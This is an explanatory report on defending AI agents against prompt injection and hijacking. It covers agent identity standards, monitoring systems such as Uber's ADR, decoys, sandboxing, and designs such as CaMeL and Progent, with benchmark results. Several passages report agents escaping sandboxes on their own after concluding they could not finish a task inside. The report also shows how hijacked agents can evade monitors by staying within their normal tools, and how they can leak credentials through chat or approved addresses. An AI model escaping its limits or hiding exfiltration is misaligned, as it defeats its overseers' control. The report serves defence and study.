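The experiment did not test tokens with narrower scopes. Its defences were a list of permitted tools, a content filter, an environment cleared of secrets and a policy check on pipelines. Goel rates the security benefit of scoped tokens as medium to high, but did not measure it. The case for them rests mainly on how access checks work. A service that correctly refuses merges does so however the model behaves, so a large trial isn't needed to show that the restriction works. A trial would be more useful for finding out how often companies set the scope too broadly or leave other credentials within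 reach.

NIST's August post, which draws on public comments, describes many of the problems as the same ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* lists shared credentials, static tokens and "overly broad access" among them. NIST's evidence is qualitative and includes no rate for any of these practices.

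### Standards are still unfinished

Kasselman and colleagues published their proposal through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Their last version dates from July 2026. According to the IETF's record, the working group on workload identity had adopted the proposal by 9 September and replaced it with its own draft. The group will now develop the text, which may still change a great deal. API Evangelist, a site that tracks standards for software interfaces, notes that the group has revised its architecture document eight times since April 2024 and has yet to turn any of its documents into a finished standard. OAuth 2.0, on which the proposal builds, is much more established.

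NIST began its project in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026). On 27 October it followed with ten principles, introduced in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST holds that preventing a confused deputy requires several of the principles together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement.

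NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans a practice guide, but NCCoE is still inviting comments on a rolling basis on the project's official page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of work. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that he also described a split between people who want to extend existing standards and a smaller group who want something new.

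### The cost of separate identities

A company with 500 developers who each run two agents would have 1,000 agent identities to manage in addition to the 500 employee accounts. Software can issue and renew the agents' tokens, but someone has to own each agent, decide what it may do and remove its access when the developer changes jobs. If those decisions are poor, every agent could have too much access even though its identity is well documented.

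Goel notes that scoped tokens also need their own infrastructure and that narrow scopes can complicate work. A developer who has to request new access several times a day may ask for a broad scope to avoid interruptions. If tokens are short-lived, an outage at the token issuer would also stop every agent that needed to renew.

The harder problem to fix is that many services cannot issue the tokens this design needs. API Evangelist suggests checking whether a provider can issue a token limited to the user who delegated the work, rather than one for a shared integration account, and says few providers pass this or its related checks. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, likewise describes a mismatch between the detailed control people expect for agents and what identity systems provide.

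If a service offers only a broad key, a company can keep the key in a gateway on another machine. The agent presents its narrow token to the gateway, which checks the request and uses the key only for permitted actions, much as the proxy in Anthropic's cloud sessions does for GitHub. The service's log may then show only the gateway's account, so the gateway has to record the user, agent and task for each request. The gateway also becomes an attractive target, because whoever controls it has the broad key. This is still safer than keeping a copy of the key on every developer's laptop, but the company has to build and maintain rules for each service. That effort is easiest to justify for services where a broad key could delete data, move money or expose customer records.

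## Can monitoring tell a hijacked agent from a working one?

A narrow token keeps an agent within its permissions, but an attacker can still misuse access that the agent needs for its task. For example, an agent that answers customer queries has to read customer files. The company depends on records of the agent's actions to notice when it reads the wrong file.

### What each record shows

Suppose injected text causes a support agent to open the file of a customer unrelated to the current case and include the file's contents in its next request to the model. Several systems would record part of this.

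EDR on the host would show that the harness opened a file and had a connection to the model provider, but the entry would look the same whether the user had asked for that file or an attacker had hijacked the agent. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitoring system for agents at Uber, explains that EDR does not capture the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning or the chain of steps between the prompt and the action.

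A network proxy would show an encrypted connection to the provider, with its time and size, but normally not the content or purpose of the request. Canale and Soulis add that network records don't identify the process behind a connection, and that a model running on the laptop produces no outside traffic. Encrypted traffic still gives some clues, and they cite a study that inferred the topic of 53% of an assistant's responses from the lengths of the pieces in which it streamed them. This kind of analysis requires trained models and a place on the network to capture traffic, and it gives only a probability.

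The harness's log has the most context, because it holds the prompt, each tool call and each result in order. It is also the easiest to falsify, since an attacker at level 2 or above can usually change it.

| Record | Shows | Misses | Trustworthy against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host (EDR) | Processes, files opened, connections | The user's request; much of what happens inside virtual machines | Levels 1 to 3, if the user's account cannot alter it |
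| Network proxy | Destination, time and volume | The content of encrypted requests, local models | All levels, if traffic cannot avoid it |
| Harness log | Prompts, tool calls, results | Programs that run outside the harness | Level 1 |
| Affected resource | Each read, change or payment, and the account used | What the agent did elsewhere | All levels, unless the attacker also controls the resource |

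EDR records and harness logs are more useful together. If EDR shows that the harness opened a file but the harness log contains no matching tool call, the log may be incomplete or someone may have altered it.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

Canale and Soulis studied how well host records reveal unapproved agents. They describe the visible footprint of a running program p as:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

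β is the program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts, its file activity and the number, timing and volume of its connections. ι is identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts.

Two programs are "behavioural twins" if their behaviour is the same and their identities differ. Take a script that calls a model over the internet and passes commands to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. If its author replaces the model with an index of software packages, the result is an ordinary automation script that behaves in exactly the same way. For a detector f that considers only behaviour, and twins a and b:

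f(a) = f(b)

The detector must therefore flag both or neither. Canale and Soulis call this result trivial, but nearly identical pairs are common on a developer's laptop. For example, installing a package with npm, a standard JavaScript tool, also involves downloading over an encrypted connection and running shell commands.

Their own program, Agent Detector, combines the two kinds of evidence. Its main rule for home-made agents looks for a process that is connected to a known model service and has started a shell. It also checks settings, installed software and traces of past use.

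They tested it five times on one Windows laptop, each time with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components (such as an MCP server running alone) and 9 benign workloads. Most of the synthetic agents contacted a real AI provider every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell. Three of the benign workloads ran the same scripts as synthetic agents but contacted services unrelated to AI. The table shows what each detector flagged in most of the five runs.

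| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, script interpreters only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation, and they missed the agent that used a local model. Agent Detector also flagged the three AI components.

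Canale and Soulis warn that these results overstate how well their program works. They had corrected it after it failed on some of the same cases, and it found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, it missed one agent in every run. The sample is also too small to rank the detectors, because the true share of correct alerts could be as low as 74% for Agent Detector and as high as 91% for the rule limited to interpreters.

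Timing is the biggest practical limit. Agent Detector often identifies a provider from the laptop's temporary record of recently contacted names, which lasts one to five minutes. In the tests, the researchers scanned within seconds of an agent's start. The deployed version scans once an hour and would usually miss an agent that kept a single connection open to a provider identified this way. The researchers also ran 40 scans on an agent that connected intermittently, and 15 found it. The program missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

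The test used simple behavioural rules. Canale and Soulis accept that a better rule might detect the rhythm of a model's responses and the commands that follow them, but they leave this to future work.

All of this concerns unapproved agents. None of the 12 synthetic agents had been hijacked, and Agent Detector would list an approved agent as approved even if an attacker controlled it.

### When behaviour and identity both match

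The twin argument can be extended to hijacking, although Canale and Soulis do not extend it and their test provides no evidence on it. A hijacked copy of an approved agent has the same name, publisher and model provider as a healthy one. Its behaviour can match too, because injected text works by getting the agent to use its normal tools. When it does, the hijacked agent h and the healthy agent g have β(h) = β(g) and ι(h) = ι(g), so any detector that uses only these features must treat them alike.

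Many hijacked agents won't match a working agent so closely. If an attacker installs a new program or contacts an unfamiliar server, the agent's footprint changes, and EDR may detect the change. But if the attacker stays within the agent's usual tools and services, the defender has only the task, the data the agent touched and where the agent sent it to examine.

In the support example, the agent is allowed to open customer files and contact the model provider. The evidence of hijacking is that it opened the file of a customer unconnected to the case. A monitor can recognise this only if it knows which case the agent was working on.

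Monitoring has to identify an upload's destination more specifically than by internet address. In Darktrace's test, the upload went to Claude Code's usual address, and only its size might have looked suspicious.

### Comparing the session with the request

Uber's Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR) system gets the task from the harness. A sensor on each laptop reads the databases and logs that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store locally, and uses them to reconstruct whole sessions, including the prompt, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the MCP servers available to it. Li, Hu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a ticket in Jira, a project-tracking service. If the agent then reads the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and makes a web request, its actions plainly don't fit what the user asked for.

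Two language models look for such mismatches. GPT-4o screens every session and dismisses only those that seem clearly harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policies.

The team tested ADR on its own benchmark of 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks. ADR caught 28 of the attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms. Three existing detectors each caught between 8 and 17 attacks and falsely flagged between 30 and 40 harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, which the team did not design, ADR caught all 38 attacks and falsely flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks.

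ADR did worst on attacks that abused permissions, catching one of five. The sample is tiny, but this category is the closest to a hijacked agent misusing its own access. The first model also screened out some attacks that the second would have caught. When the team sent every session straight to the second model, detection rose to about 80%, with two false alarms, and the cost rose by 29%.

Uber ran ADR for more than ten months, and it grew to cover over 7,200 machines and 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be true and 49% false. The other 17% were real but harmless, mostly caused by Uber's own security testers. Many of the false alarms came from long, complicated sessions, such as analyses of large codebases.

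Most of the true alerts involved credentials that employees had accidentally shared outside the company's network, so the deployment is good evidence that ADR finds leaked secrets. The evidence on hijacking comes from exercises. In one, the team re-enacted an attack in which a malicious email created a Jira ticket containing hidden instructions. ADR detected the injection, the theft of credentials and the outgoing transfer.

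The sensor runs once an hour, and credentials had often left the company by the time anyone saw the alert. Uber then added a check inside Cursor and Claude Code that scans each prompt for secrets and can block the prompt before it reaches the model. Of 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. Simple pattern matching works here because credentials have recognisable formats, but the check would not detect an agent sending a customer's complaint to the wrong person.

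ADR's main weakness for levels 2 and 3 is that its evidence sits on the laptop, where an attacker may be able to change it before the next hourly reading. A gateway between the agent and its model or tools would be harder to tamper with. Li, Hu and colleagues decided against relying on one because it would require changes to the harness, not work with streamed responses and miss some of the context.

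These records also reveal a lot about employees. Uber keeps them for 13 months, removes secrets where it can and lets only security staff see them. Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector never to read prompts, but still advise European companies to assume that it needs a data protection impact assessment. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before introducing this kind of monitoring.

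### Comparing actions with a declared task

ADR relies on a model to judge whether an agent's actions fit a request. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes fixing the permitted actions before the work starts. Its system, AEGIS, is for supercomputing clusters, where many researchers' agents share machines and storage.

An attacker who hijacks an authorised agent can make it hide stolen data in its encrypted requests to the model provider. Identity and permission checks succeed because the agent has valid credentials. Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which searches outgoing traffic for sensitive content, cannot read the requests.

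AEGIS doesn't read them either. It looks for the actions that surround the leak:

1. **Declare the task.** The user or operator lists the files, destinations, tools and amounts of data that the job needs. A language model can draft this profile from a description of the task.
2. **Fix the profile.** AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.
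3. **Record the actions.** Probes in the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, record which files the agent opens, how much it reads and writes, where it connects and which programs it starts.
4. **Compare.** Every second, each machine sends a signed record to a central verifier, which checks it against the profile.
5. **Respond.** Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to storage, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

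The support agent's profile would list only the records for the current case. Opening another customer's file would violate the profile even if the next request to the model provider looked normal.

Li, Niu and colleagues ran four kinds of attack three times each. AEGIS detected all 12 attacks, typically about half a second after the injection. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had usually leaked. That is a tiny part of a large dataset, but a 128-bit encryption key takes up only 16 bytes, so a small secret would already be gone.

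In replays of the same four attacks, DLP, file auditing and a strict sandbox each detected two. Software that analysed each agent's behaviour in isolation detected none. In one of the attacks, one agent left data in a shared folder and a second agent sent it out. AEGIS detected the combination because its verifier compares file access across agents.

The researchers designed both the attacks and the profiles, and the result depends heavily on the profile. When they reduced the profile to a basic list of file paths, AEGIS detected none of the four attacks. They acknowledge that an agent can do anything an overly broad profile allows, and they recommend that a person review profiles where security matters most. AEGIS also relies on an intact kernel, so it offers little protection at level 4 on the machine it monitors.

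This design would be hard to move to office laptops. A cluster's scheduler starts each job with a defined purpose, whereas a developer might ask an agent why a build is slow and ten minutes later ask it to tidy up the documentation. A profile broad enough for both requests would permit many harmful actions. The design would work much better for agents with repetitive jobs, such as processing invoices.

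### One hijacked session in 10,000

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts, because hijacked sessions are rare. Suppose that a company has 10,000 agent sessions a day, roughly Uber's volume, and that one of them has been hijacked. Its detector catches 95% of hijacked sessions and falsely flags 1% of healthy ones. On an average day:

true alerts = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alerts = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

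There are about 105 false alerts for every true one, so the chance that any given alert is real is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each alert, the company has to pay for 25 hours of work a day. Catching every hijacked session would raise the 0.9% only to 1.0%. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Chance that an alert is real |
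|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

When about one healthy session in 10,000 (0.01%) triggers a false alarm, an alert is as likely to be real as false. If only one session a month were hijacked, rather than about one a day, the false-alarm rate would have to be about thirty times lower to keep those odds.

Published tests are too small to show rates like these. ADR raised no false alarms in 260 harmless benchmark tasks, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, which would mean some 120 false alerts a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a company would need about 30,000 healthy sessions with no false alarms. Uber has that many sessions in three days, but someone would have to confirm that they were healthy.

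In Uber's deployment, about half of the alerts were real, compared with 0.9% in this example. A likely reason is that employees expose credentials much more often than attackers hijack agents. The same detector could therefore still perform badly on hijacking.

Requiring a second detector to agree with the first could reduce false alarms. If the second also flagged 1% of healthy sessions, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only 0.01% of healthy sessions would trigger both. Detection would fall from 95% to about 90%. However, their mistakes are probably related, because a long and complicated session could easily confuse both.

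The company can also limit monitoring to sessions that touch its most important data. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 sessions touch payroll data, and the hijacked session is among them. The original detector would produce about one false alert a day if it were applied only to those 100. This approach requires the company to decide in advance which data matters most, and it would miss an attacker who wants something else.

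### Decoys

With a decoy, monitoring only has to detect whether anyone has used it, because no legitimate task should need it. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the researcher Spitzner with formalising the idea and lists his four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. If anyone uses a fake credential, for example, the company receives an alert.

Decoys are outcome-based controls. *How do I verify an AI agent hasn't been hijacked* (2026), from Tracebit, which sells decoys, points out that the company need not first decide whether the cause was prompt injection, a compromised tool or an agent error. Fake credentials have another advantage on a compromised laptop because the service that receives them can raise the alert, out of the attacker's reach. An alert for opening a fake file usually depends on software on the laptop.

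*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys against attacking agents in a small laboratory. The agents ran on small local models and tried to export records from a mock service that leaked a real key. In the first study, the decoys sat beside the leak. The agent ignored them, read the real key and exported the records within six requests. The study ran only one session for each arrangement of decoys, but the result shows that an attacker with a working route has no reason to explore.

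The second study put the decoy in the attacker's path. Ghifiardi ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaks | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak was enough to prevent the theft. The decoy prevented no additional thefts, but it identified the attacker in 19 sessions and let the service block further requests. With 20 sessions per condition, the true rate of successful theft after the leak was removed could still be as high as 16%.

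Attackers may also recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents could skip machines they suspected of being traps. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for fake credentials placed among real ones in the text an agent can read:

P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real credentials, k the number of decoys and β the chance that the monitor misses a leaked decoy. With one real credential, four decoys and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. The formula assumes that the attacker takes one credential at random. If a settings file shows which credential the database uses, the attacker can choose that one, and the chance of detection falls towards zero. An attacker who copies every credential and tries them all would almost certainly set off an alert.

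More decoys also give healthy agents more chances to make a mistake. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy it found instead, and lost its access. This happened once in a small experiment, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes usually happen. But if one healthy session in 10,000 touched a decoy, the company in the earlier example would already be at even odds.

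Tracebit accepts that a company's approved agents will eventually set off its decoys. Its product steers those agents away from the decoys and labels each alert by whether the agent was approved. The label helps with unapproved agents, but Tracebit advises analysts to treat an approved agent's contact with a decoy as a question about the agent's scope. If that agent has been hijacked, an analyst who follows the advice might give a real attack low priority.

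Decoys also fail to detect any attack that stays within the agent's task. A support agent that leaks only the customer file it was asked to read has no reason to touch a decoy.

A touched decoy is strong evidence but not proof, so Ghifiardi recommends a limited and reversible response. In the experiments, the service blocked the offending client for 15 minutes and left the others connected. In a separate test on a cloud server, a decoy login led to a block within about 0.3 seconds, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

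## How far does least privilege contain the damage?

Even a monitor that responds within a third of a second can respond only after the attacker acts. Least privilege takes effect earlier by removing access the attacker would have used. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle in 1975: every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary to complete the job. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors.

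Least privilege is outcome-based because a missing permission limits the harm from any cause. If an agent cannot delete cloud data, no malicious web page, hostile plugin or misread request can make it do so. Microsoft gives designers the converse rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an injection can bring about anything the agent can do for its user. How much least privilege helps depends on how far a company can cut an agent's permissions before the agent stops being useful.

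### Limits that the operating system enforces

A sandbox limits which files a program can open, which other programs it can start and where it can connect. The harness could apply these limits by checking each command before it runs, but it can't monitor what a command does after starting another program. For example, a developer who lets an agent run the test suite also lets it run any code the tests contain. NVIDIA's red team therefore recommends, in its January 2026 guidance, that the operating system enforce the limits, so that they cover every program in the sandbox however it started.

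NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory and recommends several more. In the parser example, injected text tells the agent to install a package of hostile code, and an old cloud credential is stored elsewhere on the laptop. The table shows how some of these controls would affect that code, assuming it runs inside the sandbox.

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Effect on the hostile code |
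|---|---|---|
| Connections to approved destinations only | Mandatory | It cannot contact the attacker's own server, but it can reach the code host and the cloud provider |
| No writes outside the project folder | Mandatory | It cannot plant itself in files that the laptop runs automatically |
| No writes to agent configuration files anywhere | Mandatory | It cannot change the agent's instructions or start-up programs for the next session |
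| No reads outside the project folder | Recommended | It cannot find the cloud credential |
| Secrets supplied from outside the sandbox | Recommended | It finds no task credentials to copy |
| A virtual machine around the sandbox | Recommended | A flaw in the sandbox's kernel does not by itself expose the laptop |

On these assumptions, the three mandatory controls would not protect the cloud data, because the code could still read the credential and use it. NVIDIA tells companies to adapt its list to their own use and risk tolerance. On a laptop that holds old credentials, the restriction on reading should be mandatory too.

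The sandbox also has to contain everything the agent starts. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole development environment inside it, including hooks and the commands that start MCP servers. An attacker who reaches the developer's account by another route, such as a stolen password, is outside the sandbox, so none of these limits apply.

An ordinary sandbox shares the operating system's kernel with the rest of the laptop, so a kernel flaw can let code out. A virtual machine has its own kernel. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, recommends remote environments over local sandboxes where possible, because they separate files and processes more strongly and take less configuration. He considers even a sandbox's basic guarantee of containment weak. Agents have escaped from sandboxes when told to, and have also done so without being told, after concluding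 that they could not finish the task inside.

### What slowed NVIDIA's testers

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. Most were connected to a chat service, and many held one employee's credentials but would answer anyone on the internal network.

Two controls clearly hindered the testers. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Tight egress limits forced the testers to do everything through the agent instead of connecting to its machine directly. They had to keep the agent cooperative, get past its output filters and restart it when it began refusing. This slowed them down and made their results less reliable.

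Neither instructions to avoid dangerous actions nor a second model that judged the first one's commands gave much protection. The second model treats installing packages and running tests as normal for a coding agent, but either action can run an attacker's code. The testers also got around egress limits by leading agents, over a long conversation, to reveal several credentials in the chat itself.

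These findings come from experience, not measurement. NVIDIA does not give the number of agents or how often each control held, and its recommendations include its own sandbox product, OpenShell. The testers could also talk to the agents and read the replies, which the author of a malicious web page usually can't do. The leak through the chat is still instructive because nobody had recognised the chat as an outward channel.

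### Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment

Developers often supply passwords to a program as environment variables, which stay in memory and off the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only a company's own code runs in that environment. An agent that can run commands can print the variables, so this practice doesn't keep the passwords from it.

One alternative is a credential proxy, which adds the secret to the agent's request on the way out, as in Anthropic's cloud sessions. But McKerchar points out that the agent still writes the request. If the proxy will attach a secret to any request, a hijacked agent can send one to the attacker's server with the secret attached.

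McKerchar's stronger design is a sealed tool. The agent chooses a tool, such as one that lists firewall rules, and fills in its parameters. An isolated process then makes the whole call in a fixed form to a fixed address and returns only the result. The agent can't redirect the secret, but it can use only tools that someone has defined in advance. McKerchar found no single project that provides the complete design.

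Hiding a credential inside a tool doesn't limit what an agent can do through that tool. If the tool can delete a database, a hijacked agent can use it to delete the database, so the credential still needs a narrow scope.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time can miss the danger of combining them. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

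The agent in the parser example has all three. It reads a private repository, some of the text there comes from strangers, and it can open a draft pull request. Each permission looks reasonable for fixing a bug.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule and extends it beyond theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

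- it processes untrusted inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new messages from anyone, searches the user's old mail and sends replies, so it has all three properties. If the user had to send each reply personally, the assistant would have only two.

The rule is a useful test, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a copy of Meta's post, labels any combination of two properties "safe". An agent that reads public comments and updates the company's public website has no private data to leak, but an attacker could still use it to publish false prices.

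The rule applies within a session, but McKerchar notes that an injection can write itself into an agent's persistent memory and take effect every time the agent loads that memory. An agent might read web pages on Monday without access to private data, then work on confidential files on Tuesday without access to the web. Taken separately, each session satisfies the rule. But if Tuesday's session reads a note that Monday's session left, the company has to count that note as untrusted input.

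### Stolen data at an approved address

Egress control must leave open the channels an agent needs for its work. Suppose the company lets the parser agent connect only to the code host, the model provider and the cloud provider. The attacker can have an account with any of them. A proxy that checks only the address can't tell the company's repository from the attacker's, because both are on the same code host.

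*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) observes that if a company permits outgoing mail, a prompt-injected agent can send sensitive data out in a plausible-looking email.

A company can make the check more specific. If the proxy attaches the company's own credential and refuses any other, as Anthropic's does for GitHub, the agent can't sign in to the attacker's account. McKerchar also suggests recording a fingerprint of each known secret and the service it belongs to, then blocking the secret if it is sent anywhere else. That could catch the cloud credential on its way to the code host, but not source code, which has no fixed form to match.

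To avoid compiling the list by hand, McKerchar would assume the first observed use of a secret is legitimate. If nobody has used an old credential since monitoring began, the first observed use could be the theft.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent keep all three properties but restricts how they interact. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design and give the example of an agent that must find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message:

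1. **Plan.** A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract the address, send the message.
2. **Extract.** A quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools.
3. **Label.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
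4. **Check.** Before each tool call, a policy examines the labels on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

Text hidden in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the text. The text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The label shows that the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the message. But Bob's real address came from the same channel, so the policy would also block a message to him unless the user or a trusted directory confirmed his address.

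*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) separates these two protections. Dividing the models fixes which actions can happen and in what order (the control flow). It doesn't protect the values that fill in those actions and determine which branch runs (the data flow). Protecting the data flow takes the labels and policies, which need tools with clear meanings. A policy can allow or block "send this email to that address", but a click at a point on the screen might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement.

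They adapted the design to agents that operate a graphical screen. Since the planning model can't see the screen, it has to write branches in advance for whatever might appear. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models working without the restriction.

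An attacker could still exploit the plan's branches, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An agent following a plan to close cookie notices will click on an advertisement made to look like one, and the click can lead to a malicious site. Fixing the control flow in advance didn't prevent this because the planner had already approved the click. The researchers tested cross-checks against the page's code and against a second model, and they consider any such defence probabilistic.

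CaMeL's own checks happen one tool call at a time, which can waste work. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a security alert at length and only then tries to disconnect the affected machine, which needs approval from the incident response team. If the plan never asks for that approval, CaMeL finds out at the last step. Their extension converts the plan into a finite set of states and checks it before anything runs, against rules such as:

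Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

It can also require that every ticket the agent opens is eventually closed. A monitor that can only stop actions can't enforce such a rule, but a checker can reject a plan with a path on which the ticket stays open. If a plan fails the check, the planning model receives the failing path and tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

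### Permissions that follow the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's structure unchanged and puts ordinary software between the agent and its tools. The software checks every call against a policy, which is a list of rules on tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, one rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Before a change takes effect, a solver, which is a program that decides logical questions, compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. The change is a narrowing if:

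every call that P′ allows, P also allows

Narrowings take effect automatically, and anything that adds permissions needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink unless someone agrees to extend them.

In Shi and colleagues' example, Alice asks an agent to do the tasks in an email she sent herself. The first policy allows the agent only to find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to her Slack account, so the agent needs new permissions to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent messages contains an injection asking the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which would also need a new permission.

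The solver correctly identifies both requests as expansions but can't determine which one Alice wants, so a person has to decide. Only 6% of policy changes in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, so these decisions would not come up often.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB, with little effect on useful work. In these tests the system automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to simulate a careless user. The low rates therefore depended partly on the policy-writing model not proposing harmful permissions. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

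*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, that people make errors when writing those policies, and that hostile tool results might lead the system to relax them. The approval step addresses this last risk only if the approver pays attention. Progent governs tool calls but not text, so it would not have stopped NVIDIA's testers from collecting secrets in a chat.

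### Attack success and completed work

Shi and colleagues' main tests used fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests left out designs like CaMeL and Progent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both against an adaptive attacker, a language model that wrote an injection, received only a count of how many times it worked, and revised it over six rounds.

The table gives their results on three of AgentDojo's task groups. In each cell, the first figure is the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack, and the second is the share of adaptive attacks that succeeded.

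| Model | No added defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 63.2% / 7.7% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 57.9% / 3.6% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 38.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

Both designs held up well against this attacker. A more persistent attacker might do better, since Ma and colleagues allowed few rounds and did not let theirs simply reuse a known injection.

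Agents completed far fewer tasks under CaMeL. GPT-5.4-mini kept 68% of its completed tasks here and GPT-4o-mini kept 39%, whereas *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. The choice of model seems to matter a lot, because the planner has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data.

Whether CaMeL is worth using also depends on how well the model resists injection on its own. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 7 to 2 out of 389, but it also reduced completed tasks from 40 to 23 out of 57. A company might accept that trade-off for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that drafts meeting notes.

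Progent appears to offer the better trade-off in this table, but its advantage disappeared on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended work such as shopping and managing code repositories. Completed tasks fell from 28 out of 60 to 4 with GPT-4o-mini, and from 22 to 1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an attack was present, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed the user's task 12.0% of the time and the attacker's 12.7%.

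A newer design, ROPE, did much better on the same benchmark. It accepts a sensitive argument, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value back to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 26 of the 60 tasks, and 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded. ROPE and AutoDojo share four authors, so an independent test would be welcome.

### What products have adopted

McKerchar reported in 2026 that no mainstream agent harness, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. Some products have begun to use related ideas, but most of them are not coding agents that run on developers' laptops.

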